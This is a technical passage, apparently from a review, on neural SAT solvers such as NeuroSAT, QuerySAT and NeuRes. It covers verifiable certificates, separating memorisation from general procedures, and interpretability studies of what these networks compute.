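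They also set a transformer's weights by hand to carry out the solver's procedure. This transformer was built for at most 20 variables and 88 clauses, and it answered every test formula from 4 to 20 variables correctly. Their construction needs more weights as the number of variables grows, and small errors in the attention mechanism prevent any fixed set of weights from working at every size. The trained models may therefore have learned a procedure that is general within a range of sizes, like the 2-SAT transformer of Palumbo and colleagues. Their failure on longer formulas does not show that they succeeded at trained sizes by memorising.

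A general-purpose language model is harder to test in this way, because the experimenter usually can't retrain it on chosen sources and doesn't know which formulas it has already seen. It provides only one row of the matrix, but the experimenter can still vary the columns, for example by giving it fresh random 3-SAT formulas of increasing size at clause-to-variable ratios around 4.27. The model should also have to give a satisfying assignment, so that it can't succeed by guessing from the ratio alone.

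The rules about tools matter as much as the choice of formulas. A model that can run code can pass the formula to a conventional solver in a few lines, so its score measures whether it can translate the problem and use the solver. A model that can't run code has to search in its written reasoning, and limiting the length of that reasoning has the same effect as limiting the number of rounds in a graph network.

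## Requiring an answer that can be checked

A network that outputs only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" can be right half the time by guessing. If it has to output a certificate, meaning a satisfying assignment or a proof of unsatisfiability, guessing is almost useless, and a simple program can check the answer.

Take a random formula with 40 variables and 170 clauses of three literals each, which is about as likely to be satisfiable as not. Any given assignment satisfies one clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all of them with probability

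$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{170} \approx 1.4\times 10^{-10}$$

or about 1.4 in ten billion. Guessing 33 labels in a row is about as unlikely. If we consider only satisfiable formulas, the chance roughly doubles, which makes no practical difference. SR formulas are similar. Mojžíšek and colleagues found that a random assignment violates about 21 of the 228 clauses in an average 40-variable SR formula, and with SR's mix of clause lengths the chance of violating none is about 2 in ten billion.

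The chance of solving a formula by luck also depends on the number of attempts. A network that proposes a new assignment in each of 4,000 rounds has about a one-in-a-million chance of solving the 40-variable formula by luck. But a formula with ten variables has only 1,024 assignments, so the same network could solve it just by trying different ones.

A network can also find a valid assignment through a shortcut. If a generator builds every formula so that setting all variables to true satisfies it, a network can solve them all by always giving that answer. Swapping randomly chosen variables with their negations removes this shortcut.

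### Reading assignments out of NeuroSAT

NeuroSAT has no output for an assignment, because its training target was a single bit. Selsam and colleagues recovered assignments from the vectors that the literals have after the last round. First, a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides these vectors into two clusters with centres Δ₁ and Δ₂. Then, for each variable, a program checks whether

$$\|x_i-\Delta_1\|^2+\|\bar{x}_i-\Delta_2\|^2 < \|x_i-\Delta_2\|^2+\|\bar{x}_i-\Delta_1\|^2$$

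where x_i and x̄_i are the vectors of the variable and its negation. Variables that pass get one truth value and the rest get the other. Nothing indicates which cluster means "true", so there are two candidate assignments, each the exact opposite of the other, and the program tries both.

In the four-clause formula solved by hand at the start, the vectors of ¬x, y and z might end up near Δ₁ and those of x, ¬y and ¬z near Δ₂. If the first cluster means "true", then x is false and y and z are true, which is the solution. The opposite assignment violates (¬x ∨ z).

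The clustering does not use the clauses, so it cannot be solving the formula. Checking the two candidate assignments only determines which one to choose, which is one bit of information. For a 40-variable formula, the other 39 bits of the assignment must come from NeuroSAT's vectors.

The results on new SR(40) formulas, with 26 rounds, were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, all formulas | 85% |
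| Correct labels, unsatisfiable formulas | 96% |
| Correct labels, satisfiable formulas | 73% |
| Satisfiable formulas with a decoded solution | 70% |

The small gap between 73% and 70% suggests that NeuroSAT usually answers "satisfiable" because it has found a solution. If all the solved formulas were among those it labelled satisfiable, about 96% of its correct "satisfiable" answers came with a valid assignment.

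When NeuroSAT answered "satisfiable" without a decodable solution, it did no better than guessing. For every 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable formulas, it gave about three such answers that were right and four that were wrong. We could ignore its labels and answer "satisfiable" only when a decoded assignment passes the check. That rule would be right on 70% of the satisfiable formulas and all the unsatisfiable ones, so its overall accuracy would also be 85%.

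96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas is no evidence that NeuroSAT can prove unsatisfiability. The same rule scores 100% on them without proving anything, because it answers "unsatisfiable" whenever it finds no solution. NeuroSAT's low-confidence "unsatisfiable" answers appear to be the same kind of default.

A better measure is how often an "unsatisfiable" answer is right. On SR(40), NeuroSAT was right in 96 of every 123 such answers, or 78%. On SR(200), it solved only 25% of the satisfiable formulas when given extra rounds. If it called every other formula unsatisfiable, those answers would be right only 57% of the time, even though it would classify every unsatisfiable formula correctly.

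### QuerySAT: checking during the computation

NeuroSAT's assignments are checked only after it has finished. QuerySAT, which Ozolins, Freivalds and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver*, introduced, evaluates trial assignments while it runs. These trials, or queries, can give each variable any value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The value of a clause c is

$$V(c)=1-\prod_{\ell\in c}\big(1-v(\ell)\big)$$

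where v(ℓ) is the value of the literal ℓ. A plain variable keeps its value from the query, and a negated one gets 1 minus that value. If all the variables are 0 or 1, V is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not.

Giving the variables fractional values reveals more about the clauses. With x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, the clauses (x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y), (¬x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ ¬y) have the values 0.28, 0.82, 0.92 and 0.98, so the value identifies the clause. Ozolins and colleagues prove that, with precise enough numbers, one query can identify an entire formula in this way.

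In each round, QuerySAT produces up to 128 queries in parallel and receives the value of every clause for each query. It also receives a gradient, which shows how to change each variable to reduce the total violation. It then updates its vectors and outputs an assignment, stopping early if that assignment satisfies the formula. The training signal comes from the same clause values, so training needs no solutions from a solver.

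Ozolins and colleagues compared QuerySAT with a baseline, the simplified NeuroSAT architecture from NeuroCore, which they retrained to output assignments using the same training signal. Both networks were trained on satisfiable formulas with 32 rounds. With 4,096 rounds in testing, QuerySAT solved 99.1% of SR-type formulas with up to 200 variables and 93.3% of random 3-SAT formulas with up to 405. The baseline solved 50.8% and 57.6%. On graph-colouring problems, QuerySAT solved 98.3% and the baseline solved none.

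The baseline could also stop early, so early stopping does not explain the difference. But the two networks differ in more than the queries, so comparing them does not show how much the queries contribute. A second experiment added queries to the baseline without changing the rest of its architecture. The table gives the share of formulas solved with 4,096 rounds, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors. The test formulas were larger than those in training.

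| Network | SR-type formulas, 100 to 200 variables | Triangles in graphs with 20 to 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.0% ± 6.2 | 70.4% ± 2.7 |
| With queries | 67.2% ± 13.5 | 84.6% ± 2.9 |
| With queries and gradient | 75.5% ± 7.2 | 95.5% ± 2.0 |

The built-in check clearly helps on the graph problems, but on SR-type formulas the gain from queries alone is well within the variation between runs. The baseline solved most of the formulas in both tests without any queries, so a network of this kind can find solutions without a built-in check.

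When Ozolins and colleagues rounded the queries of a network trained on 3-SAT to true and false, none satisfied the corresponding formula. The solutions appeared only in the network's separate output, so the queries were not just guesses at the solution, and the network had to learn how to use the feedback.

Part of QuerySAT is general by design, because evaluating a clause works for any formula and following the gradient is a standard optimisation method. QuerySAT's success is therefore weaker evidence of what training achieved than the same success by NeuroSAT would be. A useful control would be ordinary gradient descent on the clause values, with random restarts and the same number of steps. Only QuerySAT's advantage over this control would be due to training.

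QuerySAT gives no certificate for unsatisfiable formulas. It keeps searching until it reaches its limit on rounds.

### NeuRes: proofs of unsatisfiability

Identifying a core, whether from NeuroUNSAT's decoded literals or NeuroCore's predictions, does not certify unsatisfiability, because the core still has to be refuted. Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* that refuting it can be as hard as the original problem. Their network, NeuRes, produces resolution proofs instead.

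Resolution combines two clauses that contain opposite literals. From (x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ z) it derives (y ∨ z), because x is either false, in which case y must be true, or true, in which case z must be. The four-clause core from the beginning has a proof with three steps:

1. (x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ z) give (y ∨ z).
2. (y ∨ z) and (¬y ∨ z) give (z).
3. (z) and (¬z) give the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

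A program can check each step by comparing the literals.

NeuRes starts with the same kind of graph and message passing as NeuroSAT. It then scores every pair of clauses, excludes pairs that cannot be resolved, and resolves the highest-scoring pair that remains. It adds the new clause to the graph and runs another round of message passing to update all the vectors. At each step, NeuRes also outputs a candidate assignment. It stops when it derives the empty clause, finds an assignment that satisfies the formula, or reaches a step limit.

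Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes on 8,000 unsatisfiable SR formulas with proofs from a conventional solver, BooleForce, and 8,000 satisfiable ones with satisfying assignments. The formulas had 10 to 40 variables. On new 40-variable formulas, NeuRes found proofs for 99.6% of the unsatisfiable ones and solved 96.8% of the satisfiable ones. NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas, but with much less information about each.

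These results also show that accuracy at labelling formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable can understate what a solver can do. Ghanem and colleagues trained a classifier on NeuRes's internal vectors, and it recognised only 84.3% of the satisfiable formulas, fewer than NeuRes had solved.

The program excludes invalid steps, so NeuRes has to learn which valid step to take, but not the resolution rule itself. By a rough count, a 40-variable SR formula starts with about 6,000 pairs of clauses that can be resolved, and every new clause adds more.

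A program that tried every possible resolution step would eventually refute any unsatisfiable formula, so Ghanem and colleagues counted a proof only if it had at most four times as many steps as BooleForce's. This limit is strict enough that the choice of steps matters. An earlier version of their model that did not update the vectors of existing clauses proved only 25.4% of unsatisfiable formulas, compared with 95.2% for an otherwise identical version that did.

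The final network's proofs were on average 1.15 times as long as BooleForce's. Resolving the three highest-scoring pairs at a time, then deleting unused steps, reduced the ratio to 0.57 and raised the share of all formulas solved or proved to 99.9%.

After ordinary training, about 18% of NeuRes's proofs were shorter than those of its teacher, BooleForce, both for training formulas and for new ones, so NeuRes was not just reproducing the teacher's proofs. Ghanem and colleagues then used the shorter proofs as new training targets and repeated the process, which reduced the total length of the training proofs by 32%.

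A checked proof, unlike NeuroSAT's 96%, cannot result from answering "unsatisfiable" by default. A network that had stored only a few small cores could not produce such proofs for SR formulas either, because their contradictions usually involve most of the variables.

How well NeuRes chooses steps on other formulas is less clear. Ghanem and colleagues compared it with NeuroSAT on satisfiable formulas with up to 200 variables, which does not show whether NeuRes can still find proofs of unsatisfiability at that size. Failure on large pigeonhole formulas would not be a sign of memorisation, because even their shortest resolution proofs are extremely long.

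### Correct answers that differ from the training solver's

If a formula has several solutions, we can compare the network's answer with the one from the solver that made the training data. *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (Hahn, Kreber and colleagues, 2020) did this for transformers trained on one solution per formula.

Most of their formulas were in linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which adds statements about time, such as "a holds until b does". A solution to an LTL formula is a trace, which describes what is true at each moment of an infinite sequence. They also trained on propositional formulas with up to five variables and on CNF formulas with up to 15 variables from a version of NeuroSAT's generator. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

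| New test formulas | Correct | Identical to the solver's answer | Correct among answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL, common specification patterns | 96.8% | 69.1% | 90% |
| LTL, random | 98.5% | 83.8% | 91% |
| Propositional, random | 96.5% | 58.1% | 92% |
| CNF | 65.1% | 56.6% | 20% |

For the formula b ∨ ¬(a ∧ d), for example, the solver set a to false, while the transformer set d to false. Both answers are correct whatever values the other variables have.

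In the first three rows, about nine in ten of the transformer's outputs that differed from the solver's were correct. This is evidence against the transformer having only learned to imitate the solver. If it had, the differences would be copying errors, and most copying errors would be wrong.

Luck can explain only a small part of this. With five variables, there are ten answers that each fix one variable, and three of them solve the example formula. An answer chosen at random from the nine that differ from the solver's answer would be right 22% of the time, far less than 92%.

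However, some of the differences may be trivial. Hahn and colleagues compared answers as text, and an answer may leave out variables whose values do not matter. If the solver's answer is "c is true", then "c is true and e is false" is also correct but counts as a different answer. A stricter comparison would count two assignments as different only if neither contains the other.

The CNF result is the most relevant to SAT solvers and the least impressive, since four in five of the answers that differed from the solver's were wrong. CNF formulas from this generator probably have few solutions, so there are fewer correct answers besides the solver's own. The 20% that were correct is still far more than random assignments would achieve with 15 variables, but some of those could be near-copies of the solver's answer.

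Stronger evidence comes from 5,704 LTL formulas that the solver had failed to solve within 60 seconds, so the transformer had no solver answers to copy. It gave a correct trace for 83% of them, although they could be twice as long as its training formulas. But the formulas combined the same 55 specification patterns as the training data, so familiarity with the patterns may have helped.

A network that reproduced a solver's answers on all new formulas would have learned something equivalent to the solver's general procedure, so matching the solver would not prove memorisation either.

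Training on one solution per formula can also cause failures unrelated to memorisation. Li and colleagues trained NeuroSAT's architecture on assignments from a solver and found that it solved only 0.27% of satisfiable formulas in their easy community dataset. When they used QuerySAT's training signal, which accepts any solution, it solved 89.3%. On easy SR formulas, training on the solver's assignments worked better: the model solved 88.5%, compared with 79.8% using QuerySAT's signal.

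Li and colleagues suspect that training on one solution biases the network when a formula has many. The way the network outputs an assignment may add to the problem. The formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) requires x and y to differ. If the training solutions make x true in half of such cases and y true in the other half, a network that predicts each variable separately does best by giving each a 50% chance of being true, which does not give a solution. A transformer that writes one value after another can choose x first and then give y the opposite value.

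### What a valid certificate leaves open

A valid certificate proves that the answer for one formula is correct, however the network found it. It does not show how often the network will succeed on other formulas, especially those from another source. Hahn and colleagues' transformer, trained on specification patterns, found correct traces for 96.8% of new pattern formulas but only 38.5% of random formulas of similar size. A transformer trained on random formulas solved 24.7% of the pattern formulas.

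Success rates for producing valid certificates need to be tested separately for each formula size and problem family, just as accuracy does. If a network produces valid certificates for 100 out of 100 independent formulas from one generator, the 95% interval for its success rate on that generator's formulas is 96.4% to 100%. This result gives no lower limit for its success rate on formulas from any other generator.

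## Inspecting what the network computes

A certificate shows that the answer to one formula is correct, and a success rate measures performance on formulas from one generator. To predict how a network will do on formulas from other sources, we need to know how it reaches its answers.

Suppose two networks each label 85% of 40-variable SR formulas correctly. The first searches for a satisfying assignment and outputs "unsatisfiable" if it finds none. The second adds up many weak statistical clues. The first network should make nearly all its errors on satisfiable formulas, and extra rounds should reduce them. The second should make errors on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, improve little with extra rounds, and fail when a new generator changes the clues.

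Researchers inspect a network by reading its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The network may not use a quantity, such as the number of violated clauses, even if researchers can read it from the activations. Palumbo and colleagues cite earlier work that makes this point, and other work suggesting that the classifier used to read the activations may have learned to compute the quantity itself. A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted.

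### NeuroSAT's votes

The sudden switch in NeuroSAT's votes, from a weak "unsatisfiable" to a confident "satisfiable", is the first clue to how it works. Selsam and colleagues recorded every literal's vote over 24 rounds on a satisfiable 20-variable formula. Shortly before the switch, scattered literals began to vote "satisfiable", but too few to affect the average. Then all the literals switched together, and the votes stopped changing. NeuroSAT seemed to behave similarly on every satisfiable formula it labelled correctly.

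After the switch, most variables had one literal with a clearly stronger vote than the other. These differences gave a satisfying assignment for this formula, but they do not do so reliably. The vectors behind the votes are more informative. Selsam and colleagues reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, and coloured each literal by its truth value in the solution that NeuroSAT eventually found. No straight line could separate the two colours before the switch, but at the switch they formed two clusters.

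The search behind this seemingly sudden discovery could be gradual. Before the switch, NeuroSAT may already have an assignment that differs from the final one in a few variables, which would be enough to prevent a clean separation. Checking this requires decoding an assignment after every round.

### Counting violated clauses after every round

Li and colleagues did this for three networks, including a NeuroSAT trained only on labels. In the early rounds, all three changed many variables at once, and the number of violated clauses fell steeply. Later they changed few variables, and most settled on one assignment, which sometimes still violated a few clauses.

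Li and colleagues compare this with GSAT, a greedy local search program that repeatedly flips the variable whose flip leaves the fewest clauses violated. Unlike GSAT, the networks flip many variables per round and do not break ties at random. They also have difficulty leaving an unsuccessful assignment once they have settled on it.

Mojžíšek and colleagues found the same steep fall followed by slow improvement. But they had trained the network in that experiment on assignments from a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many clauses as possible, and two of Li and colleagues' networks were trained directly on how well their assignments satisfied the clauses. Such training rewards satisfying more clauses, so a falling count of unsatisfied clauses is not surprising.

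Networks trained only on labels are better evidence. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained a network much like NeuroSAT on labels alone, and the assignments decoded from its vectors violated an average of 1.96 clauses in 40-variable SR formulas, compared with about 21 for random assignments. On unsatisfiable formulas the average was 2.62, where the best possible is 1. The network therefore comes close to satisfying a formula even when no assignment can, as we would expect if it were searching for assignments.

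#### Do the networks also backtrack?

Most modern complete solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which adds a new clause after each dead end to avoid repeating the mistake. Li and colleagues added such learned clauses to their formulas, and a backtracking solver could then solve them in a few steps.

The learned clauses had mixed effects on a NeuroSAT trained to find assignments for the original formulas. Adding them raised the share of satisfiable medium-sized SR formulas it solved from 37.3% to 45.5%, but lowered the share for medium-sized random formulas with three literals per clause from 41.6% to 16.5%. (The caption and the text disagree about which training condition the figures with learned clauses belong to, and only this reading fits the text.) A network that had learned to backtrack should have solved nearly all the enlarged formulas of both kinds, whereas for a local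 search, learned clauses are just more constraints to satisfy. The results therefore fit local search better than backtracking, although the network may also have failed on some enlarged formulas because they differed from those it was trained on.

Networks trained to predict labels for formulas with learned clauses reached 100% accuracy on SR data. They may have done this without learning to backtrack, because a solver's learned clauses for an unsatisfiable formula can make the contradiction obvious, or their number alone might reveal the label.

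Li and colleagues also tried to teach the networks the effect of clause learning directly, by training them to give a formula and its enlarged version similar vectors. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which is evidence against that training method but does not show that graph networks cannot learn to backtrack.

### The continuous MaxSAT account

Mojžíšek and colleagues interpret the falling count differently. They think the network carries out something like a continuous relaxation of MaxSAT, which lets variables take values between true and false so that an algorithm can improve an assignment in small steps.

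The standard example uses clauses with two literals. We represent each variable by a number that is 1 or −1, writing X for x and Y for y. We also add a reference number T, which is 1 or −1 too, and count x as true if X equals T. The clause (x ∨ y) then has the value

$$v(x\lor y)=\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{1}{4}TX+\tfrac{1}{4}TY-\tfrac{1}{4}XY$$

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if both literals are false. The relaxation replaces every number with a vector of length 1 and every product with the inner product of two vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them.

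An algorithm can now gradually turn the vectors to increase the clauses' total value. It then rounds each variable to true if its vector points roughly the same way as T, and to false otherwise. Rounding is necessary because the vectors can reach values that no assignment can. For example, if the vectors for x and y lie 60° either side of T, the clause has a value of 9/8. According to Mojžíšek and colleagues, the rounded assignment satisfies at least 87.8% as many clauses as the best possible one.

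Their network has similar components. It gives each variable a random starting vector and rescales the vector to length 1 after every round. Messages from the clauses move the vectors, and a final layer rounds them to true or false. On a satisfiable 40-variable formula, the initially scattered vectors formed two clusters within 25 rounds. Mojžíšek and colleagues report the same clustering in other architectures, including networks trained only on labels.

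The standard relaxation has no local optima in which an algorithm could get stuck. The network, however, does get stuck, and different random starts can lead it to different solutions. Mojžíšek and colleagues conclude that whatever the network optimises must have a more complicated shape.

They have not derived the objective that the network optimises, and leave this to future work. For now the account is an analogy, supported by clusters and a falling count that a GSAT-like search would also produce. A direct test would be to propose an explicit objective and check whether each round improves it. A program that follows this objective should also change the same variables as the network, in the same rounds, on new SAT formulas.

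The early rounds fit a continuous relaxation slightly better than they fit GSAT, because a small step in a relaxation moves all the vectors at once, whereas GSAT flips one variable at a time.

### Familiar heuristics inside NeuroSAT

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, a more detailed study, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) searched NeuroSAT's vectors for concepts from hand-written solvers. They ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on satisfiable formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and three literals per clause. Two directions, PC1 and PC2, accounted for about 98% of the variation in its vectors, and PC1 alone accounted for about 90%.

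PC1 encodes the current assignment. A literal and its negation usually have PC1 values of opposite sign. In formulas near the satisfiability threshold, about 3% of variables were exceptions.

The most important concept in the study is support. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one there. In the four-clause formula solved by hand at the start, the solution makes x false and y and z true:

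(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z)

Here y supports the first clause, z the third and x the fourth. Both literals of the second clause are true, so no variable supports it. Flipping any one variable would therefore violate exactly one clause. A variable that supports no clause is a good candidate for a local search to flip, because flipping it violates no clause that currently holds.

Shoham and colleagues found that literals with more support had PC1 values further from zero. For formulas near the threshold, the table gives the share of variables whose PC1 value lay in the range expected for their support. It compares successful runs with failed runs that ended with about 1% of variables different from a solution and failed runs that ended with more than 10% different.

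| Clauses supported | Successful runs | Failed close to a solution | Failed far from any solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 92% | 76% | 61% |

They take this pattern as evidence that NeuroSAT needs the concept. But a failing search could cause the disordered vectors, rather than the reverse.

The architecture could also make PC1 correlate with support even if the network doesn't use support. Each clause sums the messages from its literals. If true and false literals have different kinds of vectors, this sum depends on how many of the clause's literals are true. The clause then sends a message back, which gives each literal some information about its support. A useful control would be to give vectors that encode an assignment to a network with random update weights, which might show the same correlation.

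#### Concepts that follow from something simpler

NeuroSAT's assignment after the first round matched the majority vote, which makes each variable true if it occurs more often plain than negated. In that round, every three-literal clause receives the same sum and sends back the same message, so a literal's vector can depend only on how many clauses contain it. The first assignment could therefore hardly have been anything except the majority vote or its opposite.

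The fourth concept, how often a variable appears in the formula, is also a simple count from the input. PC1 and PC2 together encode it.

The fifth is the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. Shoham and colleagues took satisfiable formulas with 1,000 variables and made each unsatisfiable by adding one clause that contradicted the values of three backbone variables. The vectors of these three variables moved to the region for unsupported variables. Adding a similar clause about three other variables left the formula satisfiable and did not have this effect.

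This experiment changes the input and checks the response, so it gives better evidence than reading activations alone. But it does not show that NeuroSAT represents the backbone. A search that only tracks violated clauses would respond the same way, because in the first case some clause must remain violated and in the second the search can satisfy them all.

On benchmark formulas with 100 variables, when NeuroSAT found a solution, no backbone variable was in the unsupported region, and when it failed, at least one was. As Shoham and colleagues note, a backbone variable must support some clause in every solution. Otherwise, flipping it would give another solution. The result is therefore good evidence that the encoding of support carries over to new formulas, but it adds little evidence for a separate concept of the backbone.

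#### Rebuilding the network from the concepts

Shoham and colleagues used the concepts to write NeuroSAT as a short algorithm. It starts from the majority vote and, over the first 30 rounds, works out each variable's support. After that, it changes fewer than two variables per round on average and is more likely to change those with little support. This late stage resembles WalkSAT, a local search program that picks a random violated clause and flips one of its variables.

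But the description leaves out much of what NeuroSAT does. During the first 30 rounds, NeuroSAT flips tens of variables per round and gets closer to a solution, and Shoham and colleagues say they do not know what guides it. They also built a version of WalkSAT that mostly flips variables with no support. This version reached a solution about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary WalkSAT on formulas with 1,500 variables, but NeuroSAT needed fewer steps than either version of WalkSAT. The speedup shows that support is useful in a search, but does not show that NeuroSAT uses it.

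In another test, they trained a network with 91% fewer weights than NeuroSAT to reproduce NeuroSAT's vectors. They could not train it on satisfiability labels alone. They describe its accuracy as identical to NeuroSAT's, but in their detailed results it solved only 45% of random formulas with 4.0 clauses per variable, compared with 67% for NeuroSAT, and 16% compared with 43% at 4.25. The smaller network learned from compressed copies of the vectors, which may contain much more than the five concepts, so its partial success does not show that those concepts are enough.

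#### Interventions that would test these accounts

Because NeuroSAT treats x and ¬x symmetrically, an experimenter can easily flip x in the current assignment, leaving everything else unchanged, by exchanging the vectors and LSTM memories of x and ¬x in the middle of a run. Flipping a variable with high support after NeuroSAT has found a solution violates several clauses. If the network is searching, its votes should then become less confident and later rounds should repair the assignment.

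To test whether NeuroSAT uses support, the experimenter could move a variable's vector along PC1 towards the unsupported region without changing the variable's truth value. If NeuroSAT does use support, it should become more likely to flip that variable in the next few rounds. A shift of the same size in a random direction would serve as a control.

New kinds of formula can also test an explanation, if they remove whatever made the original formulas easy. Shoham and colleagues tried formulas with a planted solution, where the generator first chooses an assignment and then draws random clauses satisfied by that assignment. NeuroSAT solved all of them. But of the seven ways to place the signs in such a clause, four make any given literal true, so a majority vote can often recover a variable's planted value from the sign it appears with most often. By a rough calculation, the vote is right for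 about 70% of variables at 4.5 clauses per variable, and about 83% at 15.

A harder test would use formulas in which half the clauses contain exactly one true literal and the other half exactly two. True and false literals would then be equally common, so the majority vote would carry no information about the planted solution. If NeuroSAT's success depends on a good starting point, it should solve fewer of these formulas. An ordinary local search with a random start should also be run on both sets, because the balanced formulas may be harder for any search.

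### Must message passing resemble local search?

The studies above describe what particular networks do. Chen and Yang (2019) argue in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability* that the architecture itself favours local search.

Chen and Yang point out that complete solvers change the formula as they work. When such a solver makes x true, it deletes the clauses that contain x and removes ¬x from the others. A CDCL solver also adds clauses. A network like NeuroSAT passes messages over the same graph in every round, so Chen and Yang conclude that it cannot simulate a solver that rewrites the graph.

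They then construct message-passing rules that imitate WalkSAT. A clause has a zero vector if the current assignment violates it. Literals in violated clauses receive random messages, and the literal with the largest message takes the vector of its negation, which represents a flip. All other literals keep their vectors.

A network can record changes without altering the graph, which weakens the argument against complete solvers. A clause's vector could mark the clause as already satisfied, and a literal's vector could mark the literal as false. NeuroSAT's architecture could carry out unit propagation in this way. Learned clauses are harder to record because they have no nodes in the original graph. The proof-producing network NeuRes adds a node for each new clause, so the argument does not apply to it.

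The WalkSAT construction also needs more than ordinary message passing. It has to find the largest message across the whole formula, but each node receives messages only from its neighbours. The construction uses new random numbers in every round, which NeuroSAT does not have.

Chen and Yang call it an open question whether graph networks can certify unsatisfiability, and they state that they do not claim to have proved it impossible. Their argument helps explain why a network might learn local search more easily than complete search. Local search needs only the current assignment and the violated clauses, whereas backtracking must also track which guesses it has already tried.

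### A transformer that tries every assignment

Palumbo and colleagues give the most complete account of what a network computes on a satisfiability problem. They study the 2-SAT transformer described earlier, which reads formulas with up to five variables as text.

In the first of the network's two blocks, the position of each clause's second literal takes in information almost only from itself and the first literal, so it ends up with a description of that clause. The second block reads mainly from these positions.

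The decision then depends on a layer of 512 neurons in the second block. Only 34 of them have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. One neuron might become active if the formula holds with the first, second and fifth variables true and the other two false. If any one of these 34 neurons is highly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

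Five variables form ten pairs, and a given assignment violates exactly one of the four possible clauses on each pair. A neuron could therefore represent that assignment just by staying inactive whenever one of these ten clauses is present. The real neurons are less regular, since some respond to several assignments, and an additional satisfying assignment sometimes makes a neuron less active.

#### Checking the account with four axioms

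Palumbo and colleagues wrote the proposed algorithm as a program and compared it with the network stage by stage. They needed a translation α from the network's activations to the program's symbols, and another in the opposite direction. Their first axiom requires the two to agree after every stage i:

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i(x)) = h_i(x)\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here x is a random formula, t_i(x) is the network's activations after stage i, h_i(x) is the program's state at the same point, and ε is the permitted error rate. The second axiom checks each stage separately, starting from the network's own activations, so errors from earlier stages do not carry over. The third and fourth axioms require intervening on the network by replacing part of it with the corresponding part of the program and checking that the final answer stays the same.

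The table gives the main results as upper limits on the error rate, with 95% confidence. In the simple version of the program, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also represent assignments that reduce its activity.

| Check | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| The program and the first block disagree about the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% |
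| Replacing the first block changes the answer | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The program mispredicts which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Setting the neurons as the program predicts changes the answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The evidence for the interpretation of the first block is strong. The clauses decoded from it matched those in every test formula, apart from the order of the two literals. Palumbo and colleagues also replaced its output with a standard vector for each clause and ran the rest of the network as usual. The answer changed for at most 4.2% of formulas, so the second block relies almost entirely on which clauses the formula contains.

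The 0.3% in the last row is weak evidence about the mechanism, although it looks like the best result. The network is right on 99.76% of formulas, so a program that solves 2-SAT correctly by any method would disagree with it on only about 0.24%. The intervention also sets active neurons to a high value, and one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable". Even if the program matched neurons with the wrong assignments, it would still activate some neuron for almost every satisfiable formula, so the answer would hardly change.

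Comparing the active neurons is more informative, because a wrong matching would fail that comparison. A formula counts as an error if even one of the 34 neurons differs from the prediction, so an error of 18.2% corresponds to about 0.6% per neuron if the errors are independent. Most errors are probably on satisfiable formulas, because all 34 neurons should be inactive on unsatisfiable ones. The detailed account may therefore be wrong in some respect for about a third of satisfiable formulas.

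Palumbo and colleagues criticise two earlier methods, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, because in practice they tend to compare outputs without directly checking the internal steps. The results above support that criticism, since the simple version preserves the answer better than the detailed one but predicts the neurons much less well.

The last step also depends on how strongly neurons are active, not only on which ones are, so it is not a pure logical "or". When Palumbo and colleagues did not raise active neurons to a high value, the intervention changed up to 13.5% of answers with the simple version and 24.9% with the detailed one. The network's own errors might be most common on formulas with a single solution, where fewer neurons respond. Checking this would show whether the account can also predict failures.

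#### A general procedure or a table of 32 entries?

The network's 34 neurons cover hundreds of millions of possible formulas and respond to combinations of clauses that never occurred together in training, so the network does not store formulas. In this sense its procedure is general, even though the test set probably contained many renamed copies of training formulas.

Trying every assignment is a poor way to solve 2-SAT, because each extra variable doubles the number of assignments to check. Following chains of implications, by contrast, would take only a few thousand steps for a 40-variable formula of ordinary length. A conventional program can generate the assignments one after another, using the same few lines of code for any number of variables, but the transformer has to check them all at once, with neurons it learned for this purpose.

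The neurons may therefore amount to a table of assignments, even if they are not a table of formulas. Training included plenty of examples for each of the 32 assignments. Each of the 600,000 satisfiable training formulas has at least one solution, so an assignment satisfies at least about 19,000 of them on average. If the network learned a separate detector for each assignment, its correctness depends on training having included examples of all 32.

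An experimenter could test this by choosing one assignment, removing every formula it satisfies from the training set, and then testing the network on formulas whose only solution is that assignment. A network that had learned a general rule for checking assignments should still recognise these formulas as satisfiable. A network that had learned a separate detector for each assignment would have none for the missing one, and should call the formulas unsatisfiable.

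The same idea applies to the axioms. Palumbo and colleagues measured the axioms' error rates on formulas from the same generator as the training data, so the rates hold only for formulas like those. Measuring them again on formulas with a single solution, or on formulas that use only three of the five variables, would show whether the program describes the network or only its behaviour on typical training formulas. These checks need no retraining, and a computer can label every formula by trying all 32 assignments.
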